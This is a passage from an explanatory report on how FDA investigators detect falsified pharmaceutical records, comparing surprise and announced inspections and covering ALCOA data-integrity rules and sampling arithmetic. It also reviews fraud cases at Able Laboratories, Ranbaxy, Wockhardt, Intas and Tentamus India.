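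Deterrence makes the figures even harder to interpret. Serious findings will fall if managers expect surprise visits and keep better records as a result, but they will rise if short notice simply lets investigators catch more. Either result would mean the policy is working, so a change in the OAI rate cannot show whether it works without information on how the plants themselves have changed.

FDA could improve its pilot by choosing at random which plants get notice and sending the same number of investigators to both groups. Even then, 250 inspections of each kind may be too few to judge by OAI alone. If announced visits end in OAI 7 percent of the time and surprise raises that rate by 60 percent, as in Eban's account of the first pilot, a standard statistical test would miss the difference more than half the time. If surprise doubled the rate, the test would have only about a three-in-four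 chance of detecting it. FDA would probably learn more by comparing investigators' specific observations, such as missing raw data or records filled in after the fact, because notice gives a plant time to hide these problems. The pilot is designed to collect documentation of those observations, along with data on time and cost and surveys of investigators.

For now, the best evidence for unannounced visits comes from individual plants, like the one where workers were backdating records on a Sunday, and from the incentive these visits give managers to follow good practice all year. Lal told Eban that "you can't have the month of January as your good manufacturing month," but a plant that expects 12 weeks' notice can come close to doing that.

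### Why FDA still gives notice

FDA has the clearest reason to give notice before it approves a drug, when investigators may need to watch the plant make it. If the plant will make the drug during only one of the next 12 weeks, investigators who choose a week at random have one chance in 12 of seeing production. When FDA decides that it needs to see production, it tells the plant early enough to change its schedule. For original new drug applications, FDA aims to give this notice 60 days ahead and no later than the midpoint of the review. This goal does not extend to generics, and FDA may still inspect for any application at any time, with or without notice.

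But inspectors often have to use the same visit to check whether the company's data are true, and 60 days is long enough to clean up many records. FDA could announce its visit for the production run and send someone earlier, unannounced, to collect the development records. That would require a second trip, so it probably makes sense only when reviewers already doubt the data.

Travel is one reason to give notice before any kind of foreign inspection. In China, a new visa process and new laws on espionage and national security slowed the second pilot. FDA had long avoided surprise visits abroad partly because transport in remote areas was unreliable and investigators needed escorts in restricted economic zones, according to FDAnews' *FDA Begins Unannounced Inspections in India* (2022).

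Foreign governments may also want advance notice of inspections. In February 2014, a month after the first India pilot began, FDA and India's health minister signed a statement calling for Indian officials to accompany FDA investigators. FDAnews' *India Not Getting Advance Notice of Inspections, Officials Charge* reports that Indian officials later accused FDA of inspecting plants without them. FDA denied this and said it was still working out how to include them. Telling local regulators about a visit creates another chance for a leak, but FDA can lose their cooperation by leaving them out. Neil Bonzagni, an FDA international relations specialist, later told an event in Mumbai that inspections used to go through local authorities and "now those are unannounced" (quoted in News India Times).

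The main drawback of surprise visits is probably the investigator time they take. If FDA sends two people on each surprise visit instead of one, a fixed number of investigators may make only half as many visits. Suppose they could make 100 announced visits alone, and 7 percent ended in OAI. They would find 7 plants with serious problems. If they instead made 50 surprise visits in pairs, and the rate rose by 60 percent to about 11 percent, they would find 5 or 6. The rate would have to double for the surprise visits to find as many. This calculation leaves out deterrence, and it underestimates surprise visits if two investigators finish sooner or cover more of the plant. Even so, FDA has too few investigators to ignore the lost visits.

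Stationing more investigators in India and China would reduce these drawbacks. Long before the 2025 expansion, investigators living there were giving plants five days' notice or less, and they can stay longer when they find something suspicious. But most of FDA's investigator posts in the two countries were vacant in mid-2024.

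## How investigators test whether records are true

An unannounced inspection gives a plant less time to tidy its files, but the investigator still has to work out whether the records are true. She does this mainly by comparing records that different people and machines made for different purposes.

### What FDA expects of a record

FDA explains its expectations in *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), a set of questions and answers for manufacturers. FDA issued a draft in 2016 after finding unreported failures, discarded results and disabled audit trails at a growing number of plants, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2018). FDA summarises its requirements with the acronym ALCOA, which stands for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate.

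| Requirement | What it means for a laboratory result | How a plant might fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The record identifies the person who did the work | Several analysts share one login |
| Legible | Reviewers can read the record for as long as the plant must keep it | The ink on a printout fades |
| Contemporaneous | The analyst records the work as she does it | She writes on scrap paper, copies the figures into a notebook later and throws the paper away |
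| Original | The plant keeps the first record, or a true copy that preserves its content and meaning | The plant keeps a printout and deletes the electronic file |
| Accurate | The record matches what the analyst did and measured | Someone types in a figure that the instrument did not produce |

The plant must also keep the information that gives a figure its meaning. FDA's example is the number 23, which is meaningless without a unit such as milligrams. For a laboratory result, this information can include the time of the test, the analyst's user ID, the instrument's ID and the audit trail.

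The guidance is not binding, but it explains regulations that are. Investigators cite the regulations, as FDA did in August 2026 when it warned a contract laboratory that its records lacked complete data from all tests (*Auriga Research Pvt Ltd*, 2026).

FDA does not seem to have revised the guidance since 2018. In June 2026 FDA's website still listed the 2018 text as final. FDA's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026), which lists guidance CDER planned to draft or revise that year, does not mention it, though CDER can issue guidance that is not on the agenda. The rules have changed more in Europe, where the European Commission has published revisions to its manufacturing guidelines on documentation and computer systems and a new annex on artificial intelligence, according to BioPharm International.

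The five ALCOA requirements apply to individual records. A record can meet all five and still mislead if the plant has hidden another record that contradicts it. FDA therefore also requires the data as a whole to be complete, which is the hardest requirement to check.

### A constructed example: one failure and one pass

Suppose a tablet must contain between 90.0 and 110.0 percent of its labelled dose. An analyst tests tablets from a new batch and gets 88.7 percent. Two hours later she tests more tablets from the same batch, gets 92.4 percent, and reports only the second result. The chromatograph she uses takes 15 minutes for each injection, which is a single run of a solution through the instrument.

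| Injection | Start time | Solution | Peak area | Result | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:10 | Reference containing exactly the labelled dose | 2,000,000 | 100% by definition | Yes |
| 2 | 09:25 | First tablets | 1,774,000 | 88.7% | No |
| 3 | 11:40 | Second tablets | 1,848,000 | 92.4% | Yes |

An investigator checks the reported figure by dividing 1,848,000 by 2,000,000, which gives 92.4 percent. The figure has factual integrity because it matches an original record. That record also meets all five ALCOA requirements, since the analyst used her own login, measured real tablets and kept the file. But the figure lacks contextual integrity because she did not report a failure in the surrounding records.

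If an investigation found that the analyst had spilled part of the first solution, the plant could invalidate the 88.7 result, but it would still have to keep that figure in the batch record, along with the report explaining the decision, so that the quality unit could see both. A passing retest does not explain the first result, and neither does a plausible theory without evidence. When some tablets made by Tower Laboratories, a manufacturer in Michigan, failed their assay and the retest, the company blamed packaging defects. FDA objected in *Tower Laboratories Ltd* (2025) that the company had not shown how those defects caused the failures.

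In the constructed example, the two results average 90.55 percent, just inside the limits, but the average would hide how far apart they are. If the test's random error has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, two tests of identical tablets should differ by 3.7 points or more only about once in a hundred times. Either something went wrong in one of the tests or the tablets vary more than they should, and the plant needs to find out which.

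FDA forbids plants from repeating tests until one passes, a practice it calls testing into compliance. Suppose a batch contains 89.0 percent of the labelled dose and the test has the same random error. A single test would reach the 90.0 percent needed to pass about 16 percent of the time. The chance of at least one pass is about 58 percent with five tests and 82 percent with ten. An analyst who kept retesting could get most such batches released, each with a genuine chromatogram to support it.

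### Looking for the missing result in the computer

Investigators can find the 88.7 in several ways, some of which only require FDA to request records by letter. But FDA has to know what to ask for, and the plant's staff decide which files match the request.

Asking for records by letter is a good way to find out that a plant lacks records it should have. According to FDA's *Fulijaya Manufacturing SDN. BHD* (2026), when an investigator in Malaysia asked for the raw data behind older microbiological tests, the plant's representative said the logbooks were not available. FDA could probably have learned this by writing to the plant.

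**Comparing the summary with the raw file.** Investigators open the electronic file behind a reported figure and recalculate the result. A printout is not enough because chromatography files are what FDA calls dynamic records, which a user can reprocess. For example, a user can make a peak look larger or smaller by redrawing the baseline from which the software measures it. In the constructed example, the first tablets needed a peak area of 1,800,000 to pass. The analyst could have reached that figure by redrawing the baseline to raise the area by about 1.5 percent. The printout would then show a pass, but the electronic file and its history should show both versions. FDA says laboratories should not regularly need to reprocess data and must keep every result when they do.

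FDA was slow to look beyond paper records. The laboratory consultant McDowall (2023) says in *Guess Who's Coming to Inspect R&D?* that investigators looked only at paper printouts in seven preapproval inspections of Able Laboratories and missed the company's fraud. FDA rewrote its instructions in 2010 to focus on electronic records, but the new instructions did not take full effect until 2012, partly because investigators had to be trained.

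A plant can copy the raw files from its computers and send them to FDA, so a remote request can support this check if FDA asks for the original files with their history and has software that can open them. On site, an investigator can also pick a figure and ask the analyst to open its file immediately, which leaves no time to prepare one.

**Reading the audit trail.** A chromatograph's audit trail should include the settings used to measure the peaks and any reprocessing. Investigators look for deleted files, repeated tests of the same sample, and times that don't make sense. *Testing into Compliance*, by ECA Academy, which trains manufacturing staff, describes an inspection in which FDA found that 36 electronic data items had been deleted at a laboratory where several people could access the raw data.

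A clean audit trail is weak evidence if analysts can switch it off. FDA recommends that the person responsible for the content of the records not have administrator rights, which allow changes to files and settings. Investigators can check this by asking an analyst to log in and seeing what she can do. If she can change the computer's clock, she can backdate a test, so the investigator should compare the file's time with a record from another machine, such as the printout from the balance she used to weigh the sample.

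FDA could have found the 36 deletions remotely by requesting an export of the audit trail, if the log was running and the plant sent all of it. FDA could also ask for a list of users and their permissions. It is much harder to check remotely whether the list matches what the system allows. A plant might show that it does by sharing a screen in a video evaluation, but it can decline to take part.

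**Looking for gaps in the sequence.** If the plant shows an investigator injections 1 and 3 of a sequence, she will ask about injection 2. If someone has renumbered the injections, their times may still reveal the gap. In the example, the reference run ended at 09:25 and the reported tablet run began at 11:40, which left time for nine 15-minute runs in between. The gap could have an innocent explanation, such as a breakdown or a long meeting, but then the instrument's logbook should record the reason.

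FDA also wants the computer to save each injection as it finishes, not at the end of the set. The audit trail should include aborted injections, and the plant should investigate them. Otherwise an analyst who saw that a peak was going to be too small could stop the run before it produced a result.

Some analysts hide a test under another name. Before testing tablets, a laboratory runs reference solutions to check that the chromatograph is working, a step called system suitability. An analyst could inject samples from the real tablets during this check, see whether they pass, and start the official sequence only if they do. FDA treats this as a violation. The trial run may be stored in a different folder, so the official sequence would have no gap.

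If FDA asked the plant to send only the official sequence, it would miss the trial run. To find it, FDA would have to request records of every injection the instrument made over a period and trust the plant to include them all. An investigator at the plant can have the analyst open every folder on the computer in front of her, and can count the instruments to check for any the plant did not mention.

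### Checking the records against the physical world

**Reconciling ingredients.** A plant that invents a batch also has to account for the materials it would have used. The imaginary batch of 2 million tablets, with 10 milligrams of active ingredient each, needs 20 kilograms of the ingredient. Suppose the plant has records of 12 such batches, which would have needed 240 kilograms. If it started with none, bought 200 kilograms and still has 15, it can have used only 185. That is 55 kilograms short, enough for almost three batches. The plant may have invented batches, put too little ingredient in its tablets or bought ingredient from a supplier it did not disclose. Ordinary weighing errors could explain a difference of a kilogram or two, but not 55.

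FDA tells investigators to report inconsistencies between a plant's records of receipt, inventory and use on Form 483. Comparing these records works fairly well remotely, because purchase and inventory records are easy to send and the supplier has its own record of what it shipped. Investigators would have to visit the plant to weigh the material it says it has left, or to check that the drums contain the right substance.

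Investigators compare signatures with attendance and equipment logs, because a signature is evidence that someone did the work only if that person was there. According to Alston & Bird, FDA warning letters have cited batch records signed by people who had not done the review, and records of work that nobody performed. If an operator signed for a blending step at 21:15, the attendance record should show that he was at work then, and the mixer's log should show that it was running.

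Investigators can also ask whether the recorded work was possible. If a laboratory reports 120 injections on one chromatograph in a day, and each takes 15 minutes, the instrument would have needed 30 hours. If a sample must incubate for five days, a microbiologist can't honestly report the result after two days.

FDA can request these logs by letter. A company might object that attendance records are personnel data, most of which the Act excludes from inspection. However, FDA says it routinely reviews records, such as shipping records, that the plant did not make to satisfy CGMP but that help reconstruct an activity. A bigger problem with remote requests is that a plant given two weeks to send a handwritten equipment log can rewrite it to match the signatures. An investigator can prevent this by photographing the log on her first morning at the plant.

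Investigators search bins and unofficial notebooks because staff who clean up an official record may leave the original data there. FDA's *Tentamus India Private Limited* (2026) reports that an investigator found two garbage bags of torn analytical records at Tentamus India, a contract testing laboratory. For one study, the official records contained only handwritten values, while the original data were in the bags. Staff had also written results and changes to test methods in personal diaries. ECA Academy's *FDA Issues Warning Letter to Contract Testing Laboratory for Inadequate OOS Investigations* reports that investigators at another contract laboratory found discarded balance printouts with weights that differed from those in other records.

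A printout can be torn for innocent reasons, such as a printer jam or a spill, but if the plant follows the rules, staff file the spoiled copy with an explanation. FDA recommends bound notebooks with numbered pages, which make it easier to spot an unofficial notebook or a missing page. It also says plants may issue numbered sets of blank forms and account for every one, since an analyst with a spare form could rewrite a record to hide bad results. FDA cited the Indian manufacturer Wizcure Pharmaa for falsifying test data and laboratory forms, according to RAPS's *FDA cites drug firms for CGMP violations, failing to provide records*.

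Bins and diaries are the evidence FDA is least likely to get remotely. A diary is a record, so the plant would arguably have to hand it over, but FDA can't request one it doesn't know about. The contents of a bin may last only until the next collection.

Investigators ask people to explain and demonstrate their work where they do it. An operator who has blended a product 50 times can usually describe what the powder looks like when it is ready, which drum is hard to open and what she does when the alarm sounds. Someone who has only filled in the form may know nothing beyond what it says. Interviews can also lead to admissions. *FDA WARNING_LETTER*, a case summary by Global Key Solutions, which sells regulatory data, reports that staff at Laboratorios Jaloma in Mexico admitted to documenting samples they had never taken.

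In the constructed example, an investigator might ask the analyst what she did between 09:40 and 11:40 before showing her that the computer recorded an injection at 09:25. The investigator might then ask a colleague the same question separately. If their accounts differ, the investigator knows where to look next, although people also forget what they did on an ordinary morning.

A records request would not obtain any of this evidence, because it lies in what employees remember and how they do their work. FDA can interview staff by video, but it can't easily tell who else is in the room, and the employee may have had days to rehearse. She may also be afraid of losing her job if she tells the truth, whether the interview is in person or by video.

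### How many records to check

Investigators can't check everything, so they take samples, and the arithmetic is the same as for tablets taken from a batch. Suppose a fraction *f* of a plant's records is false, and an investigator chooses *n* records at random. Each has a probability of 1 − *f* of being true, so the probability that all of them are true is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The probability of catching at least one false record is therefore:

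1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1 percent of the records are false and the investigator checks 300 at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one false record is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. The number of checks needed for the same chance rises quickly as false records become rarer.

| Share of records that are false | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
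| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

At ten minutes a check, 300 checks would take one investigator 50 hours, which is more than a week's work. She can usually do better by choosing records that look suspicious, such as results just inside a limit. It makes sense to check some records at random too, because the plant can guess which ones look suspicious and take more care with them.

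The formula also assumes that she picks each record independently, but in practice it is quicker to pull all the records for a few batches. Suppose that all the false records are in 1 percent of the batches, and she reads 100 records from each of three randomly chosen batches. She has still read 300 records, but her chance of picking a batch with false records is only 1 − 0.99^3, or about 3 percent.

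The most important assumption is that she will recognise any false record she checks. If she recognises only a fraction *d* of them, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *fd*)^*n*. If 1 percent of records are false and she has a one-in-ten chance of recognising each, she has only about a 26 percent chance of catching any in 300 checks. If the plant has forged the raw files to match the summaries and she only compares the two, *d* is zero and more checks will not help.

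Sampling also fails if the plant never offers the investigator the records that would expose it. In the example, the 92.4 is a genuine result with a raw file to support it, but it misleads because the list of reported results omits the 88.7. She could check every result on that list and find that each one matches its raw file.

She can partly solve this problem by sampling from a list of every injection the instrument made, rather than from the reported results, and tracing what happened to each result. If 1 percent of the injections are failures that the plant did not report, 300 random checks again give her a 95 percent chance of finding one. The same approach works with drums of ingredient that the supplier says it delivered, or with the numbers on blank forms.

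Checking records against a list works only if the list is complete and the people being inspected did not write it. A supplier's delivery list is better than the plant's own inventory, and a log that analysts cannot edit is better than one they can. If an analyst ran a failing test on an old chromatograph in a locked room, the test won't be on any list the investigator has, and she may need a tip from someone who works there. FDA's guidance gives an email address for reporting suspected data integrity problems.

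## Falsified records found on site: five cases

In each of the five cases in this section, FDA investigators found false or destroyed records at a plant or laboratory. Each case has to be compared with what FDA could have learned without a visit. In the first two cases, someone from inside the company had already told FDA what was wrong, and in others, some of the evidence was in files that FDA could have requested by letter. FDA can also buy a drug and test it.

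### Able Laboratories, 2005

Able Laboratories was a fast-growing generic drug manufacturer in New Jersey. FDA requires manufacturers to send a yearly report on each approved drug, including new results on how well the drug keeps. In August 2004, Able reported that two tablets of a painkiller combining propoxyphene and acetaminophen, from a batch stored for 12 months, had released 98.5 and 96.9 percent of their drug in a test of how fast they dissolved. The original results were 72.8 and 73.2 percent, below the 80 percent minimum.

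Able also used selected results to get rid of a test. In March 2004 it asked FDA to let it stop checking that the powder for this painkiller was evenly mixed, and submitted results meant to show the check was unnecessary. FDA agreed that September. For 12 batches, Able had left out failing results for the powder or the finished tablets. In one batch, powder from one spot in the blender contained 238.5 percent of the intended amount of propoxyphene and powder from another contained 80.5 percent, but Able reported a range of 94.7 to 105.2 percent. FDA's reviewers could not tell from the submission that Able's powder kept failing the test it wanted to drop.

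FDA's investigators had also missed the fraud in the seven preapproval inspections that relied on paper printouts. Able's record just before the scandal was less clean than those visits suggest. Redica's *Able Laboratories Inc*, an entry in a commercial catalogue of inspection documents, lists a Form 483 dated 22 February 2005, about ten weeks before the visit that exposed the fraud. Able had also recalled several products earlier that year over improper laboratory practices.

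Accounts differ on why the investigators returned. McDowall writes that someone in Able's quality control laboratory told FDA's local office about the false data, and that investigators arrived the next day. Princeton Info's *Able Laboratories Turns Toes Up*, drawing on an investigation by the Star-Ledger newspaper, reports that a recently hired chemist found a bottle of tablets that failed a shelf-life test and took it to the manager of quality assurance. She and three executives who had joined Able to open a new plant then reported the fraud to the FDA officer in charge of the investigation, which suggests that FDA had already opened one. Able credited its own internal review, according to PharmTech's *Recalls, Resignations, and Suspended Manufacturing Plague Able Labs*.

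All three accounts could be true, since a chemist may have called FDA while managers were discovering the same thing. In all three, the information came from inside the company.

Four investigators spent 29 days at Able between 2 May and 1 July 2005. Their Form 483 (FDA, 2005) listed 12 observations. They compared the paper records with the electronic files in the chromatography system, which held failing results that nobody had reported. LCGC Europe's *How Able Are You?* (2007) explains that the system never overwrote a result, which made the comparison easier. If an analyst reprocessed a file three times, the database kept all three results, with an audit trail entry for each. Able's quality unit had never reviewed those audit trails, so the analysts had little reason to fear them.

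Some of the failures were large. In a sample from a batch of nitroglycerin tablets, which patients put under the tongue to relieve chest pain, the laboratory measured 75.8 percent of the labelled dose but reported 101.5 percent. One tablet of atenolol, a heart medicine, released 30.9 percent of its drug against a minimum of 85 percent, but the laboratory reported 102.8 percent.

Analysts and supervisors replaced failing results by swapping vials and changing the settings the software used to measure the peaks. They also cut and pasted chromatogram headings so that a reviewer would think all the injections had run in sequence. One analyst kept changing the weight of a sample until the result passed.

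Recording a lower weight raises an assay result because the assay compares the drug found in a sample with the amount of tablet the analyst weighed out. Suppose she weighs out 100 milligrams of crushed tablet and finds 89.9 percent of the expected drug. If she enters the weight as 93.7 milligrams, the same peak gives 89.9 divided by 0.937, or 95.9 percent. The two percentages are the original and reported results for the batch in which FDA found altered weights, but the weights here are invented. An investigator who recalculated the result from the peak and the recorded weight would also have gotten 95.9 percent and found nothing wrong. To detect the change, the investigator would have needed the original weight, which the analyst had left out of the notebook.

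The investigators also found measurements that nobody seems to have made. The master record for a trial batch of painkillers from October 2001 contained the wrong limits for tablet thickness, 0.308 to 0.358 inch, and someone had crossed them out and written in the correct ones. But a data sheet for the batch listed 60 tablets as 0.330 to 0.334 inch thick, all close to the middle of the wrong range. In June 2005, tablets that Able had kept from the batch turned out to be within the correct limits. Most likely, whoever filled in the sheet made up figures to fit the misprinted limits.

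Able stopped production in May 2005 and recalled all 3,184 batches of its drugs. Not all of them were necessarily bad. According to Pink Sheet (2006), FDA's listed reason for most of the recalls was that nobody could be sure the company had tested the drugs properly. Of the 254 products in FDA's recall listings that year, 45 were Able's.

Able proposed to return its drugs to market by revalidating its old data under new managers, with an independent consultant to verify it. Pink Sheet's *FDA Rejects Able Labs’ Plan To Return Products To Market* reports that FDA refused and told Able to resubmit its applications with new data. Able had already filed for bankruptcy protection, and it sold its assets to Sun Pharmaceutical Industries by the end of the year. FDA's refusal was severe but hard to fault, because a consultant can check whether a figure matches its file but not whether the analyst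 who created the file did the weighing she recorded.

In *United States of America v. Dilip Patel*, the U.S. Department of Justice charged a quality control manager with conspiring from about 1999 to 19 May 2005, partly to win approvals and partly to hide failures in drugs already on sale. His salary rose from about $40,000 to about $85,000 during his time at the company. Pink Sheet's *Able continues to plead guilty in criminal proceedings* (2007) reports that six managers from the quality control department had pleaded guilty by August 2007, and that their plea agreements described "a secret project, directed by the highest levels of the company".

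Shashikant Shah, the vice president in charge of quality, later also pleaded guilty to conspiracy and received an 18-month sentence. In a separate case, the Securities and Exchange Commission accused him of selling nearly $1 million in Able shares while he knew about the faulty practices, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA debars four QC officials over Able Labs recall scandal* (2012). In 2012 FDA barred him and three colleagues from working for drug companies for five years.

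FDA did not need to be at the plant to see most of this, because the decisive evidence was in electronic files, which it can now demand by letter. But it would have had to ask for the whole database, and the department that had forged the results would have chosen what to send. A letter might have worked in May 2005, when managers who wanted to expose the fraud were in place, but probably not a year earlier, under Shah.

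Product testing might have caught a batch as weak as the nitroglycerin tablets, if FDA had happened to buy some of them and if the 75.8 result was right. Nobody knows whether it was, because Able never investigated. Testing could not have shown that the laboratory was replacing results. The strongest reason not to credit the visit alone is that investigators had already inspected the site seven times and had read the printouts, with the electronic files nearby.

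### Ranbaxy, 2005 to 2014

Ranbaxy was one of India's largest drug manufacturers, and FDA had approved many of its generics for sale in the United States. In annual reports filed in 2006 and 2007, the company gave FDA some false dates for stability tests on several antibiotics from its plant at Paonta Sahib in northern India.

Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy manager, had warned FDA before it received those reports. He had found invented data in 2004 when his superior asked him to review the company's files. He resigned and began writing to FDA in 2005.

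FDA inspected Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib factory in 2006 and found incomplete test records and an inadequate stability programme. When Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2013, it admitted that staff had done some stability tests weeks or months after the dates given to FDA. They had done other tests, which should have been months apart, on the same day or within a few days of each other. The subsidiary also admitted that staff had kept the samples in a refrigerator for unknown periods before testing them.

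The refrigerator matters because these were accelerated studies, in which a plant stores tablets in heat and humidity, typically at 40°C, to predict how they will age on a pharmacy shelf. By a common rule of thumb, the speed of a chemical reaction roughly doubles with every 10°C of warming. A drug kept at 5°C would therefore break down roughly 11 times more slowly than at 40°C, and six months in a refrigerator would age tablets about as much as 16 days at 40°C.

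FDA blocked more than 30 of Ranbaxy's drugs from two Indian plants in 2008 and applied the Application Integrity Policy to the Paonta Sahib plant the next year. In 2013, eight years after Thakur's first messages, the company pleaded guilty to seven felonies and agreed to pay $500 million in criminal and civil penalties.

The practice continued after the plea at Ranbaxy's plant in Toansa, which made active ingredients. The Sunday visit that opened FDA's India pilot took place there in January 2014. Besides the workers backdating records, the investigators found that staff had retested failed materials until they got acceptable results, without reporting or investigating the failures. FDA barred the plant from supplying the American market on 23 January, less than two weeks after the visit ended.

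Thakur's information exposed the fraud at Paonta Sahib before any investigator did. A records request might have confirmed it, because a chromatograph's files carry the date of each run and could have shown three "monthly" tests done on one afternoon. A request would not have revealed the refrigerator unless someone knew to ask about it. Testing tablets bought in the United States would have been a poor substitute, because most of the affected drugs may have been sound while they were fresh. At Toansa, FDA could in principle have requested the electronic traces left by the retesting, but the workers caught filling in old dates had left none.

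### Wockhardt, 2013

Wockhardt, another Indian manufacturer, made injectable drugs for the American market at its Waluj plant in western India. Workers there examined filled vials by eye for defects such as particles and cracks, and recorded how many they rejected. If the number of defective vials in a batch exceeded a limit, the plant had to investigate. The official batch records showed batches within that limit.

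In March 2013 FDA investigators found unofficial batch records, torn in half, in a waste area at a Wockhardt plant. The records covered about 75 batches. Many showed more defects than the limit allowed, although the official records for the same batches showed a pass. FDA stopped the plant's drugs at the border that May and sent a warning letter in July. Later that year it took similar action against another Wockhardt plant.

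A records request would have produced only the clean set. An employee could have told FDA, but the investigators made the discovery themselves. Product testing might have worked, since visible defects are among the few faults a laboratory can look for without destroying the drug. FDA could have bought several hundred vials and held them up to the light. But workers had presumably removed the defective vials they noticed. A high rejection rate shows that the filling line is in trouble and that more bad vials than usual have slipped through, but those may still be rare. Of the five cases, this is probably the one where a visit revealed the most that other methods would have missed.

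### Intas, 2022

Intas, also based in India, made generic cancer drugs at a plant near Sanand, in the state of Gujarat, and sold them to American hospitals through its subsidiary Accord. The plant's most important product was cisplatin, an old, cheap drug for testicular, bladder, lung and other cancers. Intas supplied about half of the American market for cisplatin.

FDA inspected the plant in November and December 2022. Investigators found a truck loaded with plastic bags of shredded and torn documents, including manufacturing and laboratory records. They also learned that an analyst had poured acid over torn records in a bin. In the Form 483, they described a "cascade of failure" in the quality unit's control of documents.

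The shredded records at Intas were different evidence from what investigators found at Able or Waluj. At Able, they could compare the failing result with the passing one. At Intas, most of the records were in strips, so investigators could establish that staff had destroyed them but could learn much less about their contents. A plant might shred duplicates out of carelessness or shred failing results to hide them, but an analyst who uses acid on records is presumably trying to hide something.

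Intas suspended production at the plant, and in February 2023 FDA declared a national shortage of cisplatin. In a survey of 27 American cancer centres that May, about 70 percent said they were short of it. FDA temporarily let a Chinese manufacturer, Qilu, ship an unapproved version. None of this showed that Intas's cisplatin was defective. But nobody could rely on the records that would have shown it was good, so doctors had to ration a drug that may have been fine.

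FDA would have had great difficulty finding the shredding from a distance. A letter asking for specific records might have exposed gaps, but a company can usually offer an ordinary explanation for a missing page, and FDA would not have had the truck as evidence against it. Testing the cisplatin would have shown whether the vials already in hospitals were safe, which was arguably a more urgent question for patients, but it would not have revealed the shredding.

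### Tentamus India, 2025

The last case is Tentamus India, a contract testing laboratory in Hyderabad, which received an FDA warning letter dated 3 March 2026. The National Law Review wrote that FDA found a foreign contract laboratory had "systematically destroyed" analytical records. The article doesn't name the laboratory, but the details match Tentamus. The word "systematically" is the article's, not FDA's. FDA described specific records and practices, and asked the company to find out how far the problem went.

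A laboratory like this usually reports its results to clients rather than directly to FDA, and the clients rely on them to release drugs or support applications. In September 2023 Tentamus reported that the bacteria in one sample were too numerous to count. On 30 September and 3 November it issued revised reports for the same sample and test date, both with a passing result. It had no investigation or other document to justify the change. The laboratory later told FDA that the sample was not for the American market, and that the client had directed it not to investigate because the test was "for informational purposes only". FDA replied that an agreement with a client does not override CGMP.

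Earlier inspections had found a symptom of the trouble, late record-keeping. FDA visited the laboratory, then called Megsan Labs, in September 2022 and made three observations, one of them about late records, according to a summary by Global Key Solutions. FDA confirmed in its 2026 letter that it had cited the laboratory for late records in more than one inspection. Any corrections the laboratory promised did not last, and nearly three years passed before FDA returned.

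FDA gives no reason for the visit in August 2025. When its investigator arrived, staff were trying to remove the two garbage bags of torn records. On the same day the investigator watched the laboratory manager sign a set of records and date them 6 March, five months earlier. Five maintenance forms were signed and dated 9 January but otherwise blank.

Staff also concealed the laboratory's internal audits. The company first denied using one type of audit form, then said it had last used the form 12 months earlier. The investigator found eight of these forms in a stack of papers in the microbiology manager's office. The manager said senior management had told him not to share details about audits. One form listed deficiencies found on 7 July 2025, about six weeks before the inspection. They included sample plates missing from an incubator, although the logbook showed that staff had put them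 there.

By policy, FDA does not ordinarily ask for internal audit reports, so the company might have had grounds to object openly. Instead, it misled the investigator and failed to produce other documents taken from the laboratory. FDA therefore also declared the drugs the company had tested adulterated under section 501(j), the rule against limiting an inspection.

Tentamus answered that the torn documents did not concern drugs for the United States. FDA rejected this because the laboratory used the same staff procedures and equipment for every client. It told the company to have a third party review its tests and to interview former as well as current employees, and warned that it might refuse entry to drugs Tentamus had tested. The laboratory's clients could therefore lose access to the American market even if they knew nothing about the torn documents.

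A letter could have exposed part of this, since anyone with all three versions of the bacteria report would have seen the problem, and the client presumably had them. Investigators had to be on site to see the garbage bags and the backdating, and they might have missed the bags if they had arrived even a day later. Product testing would have helped little, because FDA would have been checking a client's drug rather than the laboratory's conduct.

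### What the whistleblowers contributed

Insiders guided FDA at Able and Ranbaxy, and also at Cetero, a company that tested drugs for manufacturers. Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market* reports that Patrick Stone, an FDA agent, had made many routine visits to Cetero's Houston laboratory over a decade. The visit that exposed the fraud came after a former employee alleged that the company had tampered with records. When Stone explained why he was there, employees brought in eight carts of boxes holding five years of data from some 1,400 drug trials.

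A tip helps so much because it tells investigators where to look. In the previous section's example of well-disguised records, an investigator who made 300 random checks had about a 26 percent chance of catching a false one. Suppose an employee tells her which product to look at and how the analysts alter the weights. If half the records she now pulls are false, and she recognises nine in ten of those, she has a 95 percent chance of catching at least one in five checks.

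Tips have serious limits as a way of finding fraud. The people who know most about a fraud often took part in it. Managers at Able expected analysts to pass every batch, and McDowall writes that the alternative was being fired. By the prosecutors' dates, the fraud lasted about six years before someone's report stopped it. Thakur received about $48.6 million under a law that gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money recovered, but he waited eight years and could not have counted on being paid.

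These cases also don't show that whistleblowers find most fraud, because a company whose employees all keep quiet may never become a case. At Wockhardt and Tentamus, investigators found false records without a publicly known tip, though FDA does not always disclose what prompted a visit.

FDA also has to prove a tip. It could not have withdrawn drugs or brought charges on one employee's word, and a company accused by letter would have had time to remove the evidence. In the table, "only on site" means that the failure probably would not have shown up in a records request or product testing.

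| Case | Did a tip point to it? | Would a records request have shown it? | Would product testing have shown it? | Visible only on site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able | Yes | Probably, if FDA had obtained the entire electronic database | Perhaps for the weakest batches, but not the forgery | No |
| Ranbaxy, Paonta Sahib | Yes | Probably for the false test dates, but not the refrigerator | Unlikely | Mostly no |
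| Ranbaxy, Toansa | None publicly known | Perhaps for the retesting, but not the backdating | Unlikely | Partly |
| Wockhardt | None publicly known | No, because the official records looked sound | Perhaps, from a large sample of vials | Probably yes |
| Intas | None publicly known | Gaps at most | No | Yes |
| Tentamus | None publicly known | Yes for the revised bacteria reports, but not the torn or backdated records | No | Partly |

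## What inspections miss and how far their verdicts can be trusted

FDA eventually caught the company in all five of those cases, so they are little help in estimating how often it misses one. Investigators may never visit a plant, or may read the wrong records when they do. Their managers may play down a warning sign that investigators report. FDA may ban imports from a plant but still let in some of its drugs because patients have no other supply.

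### A plant that nobody had visited

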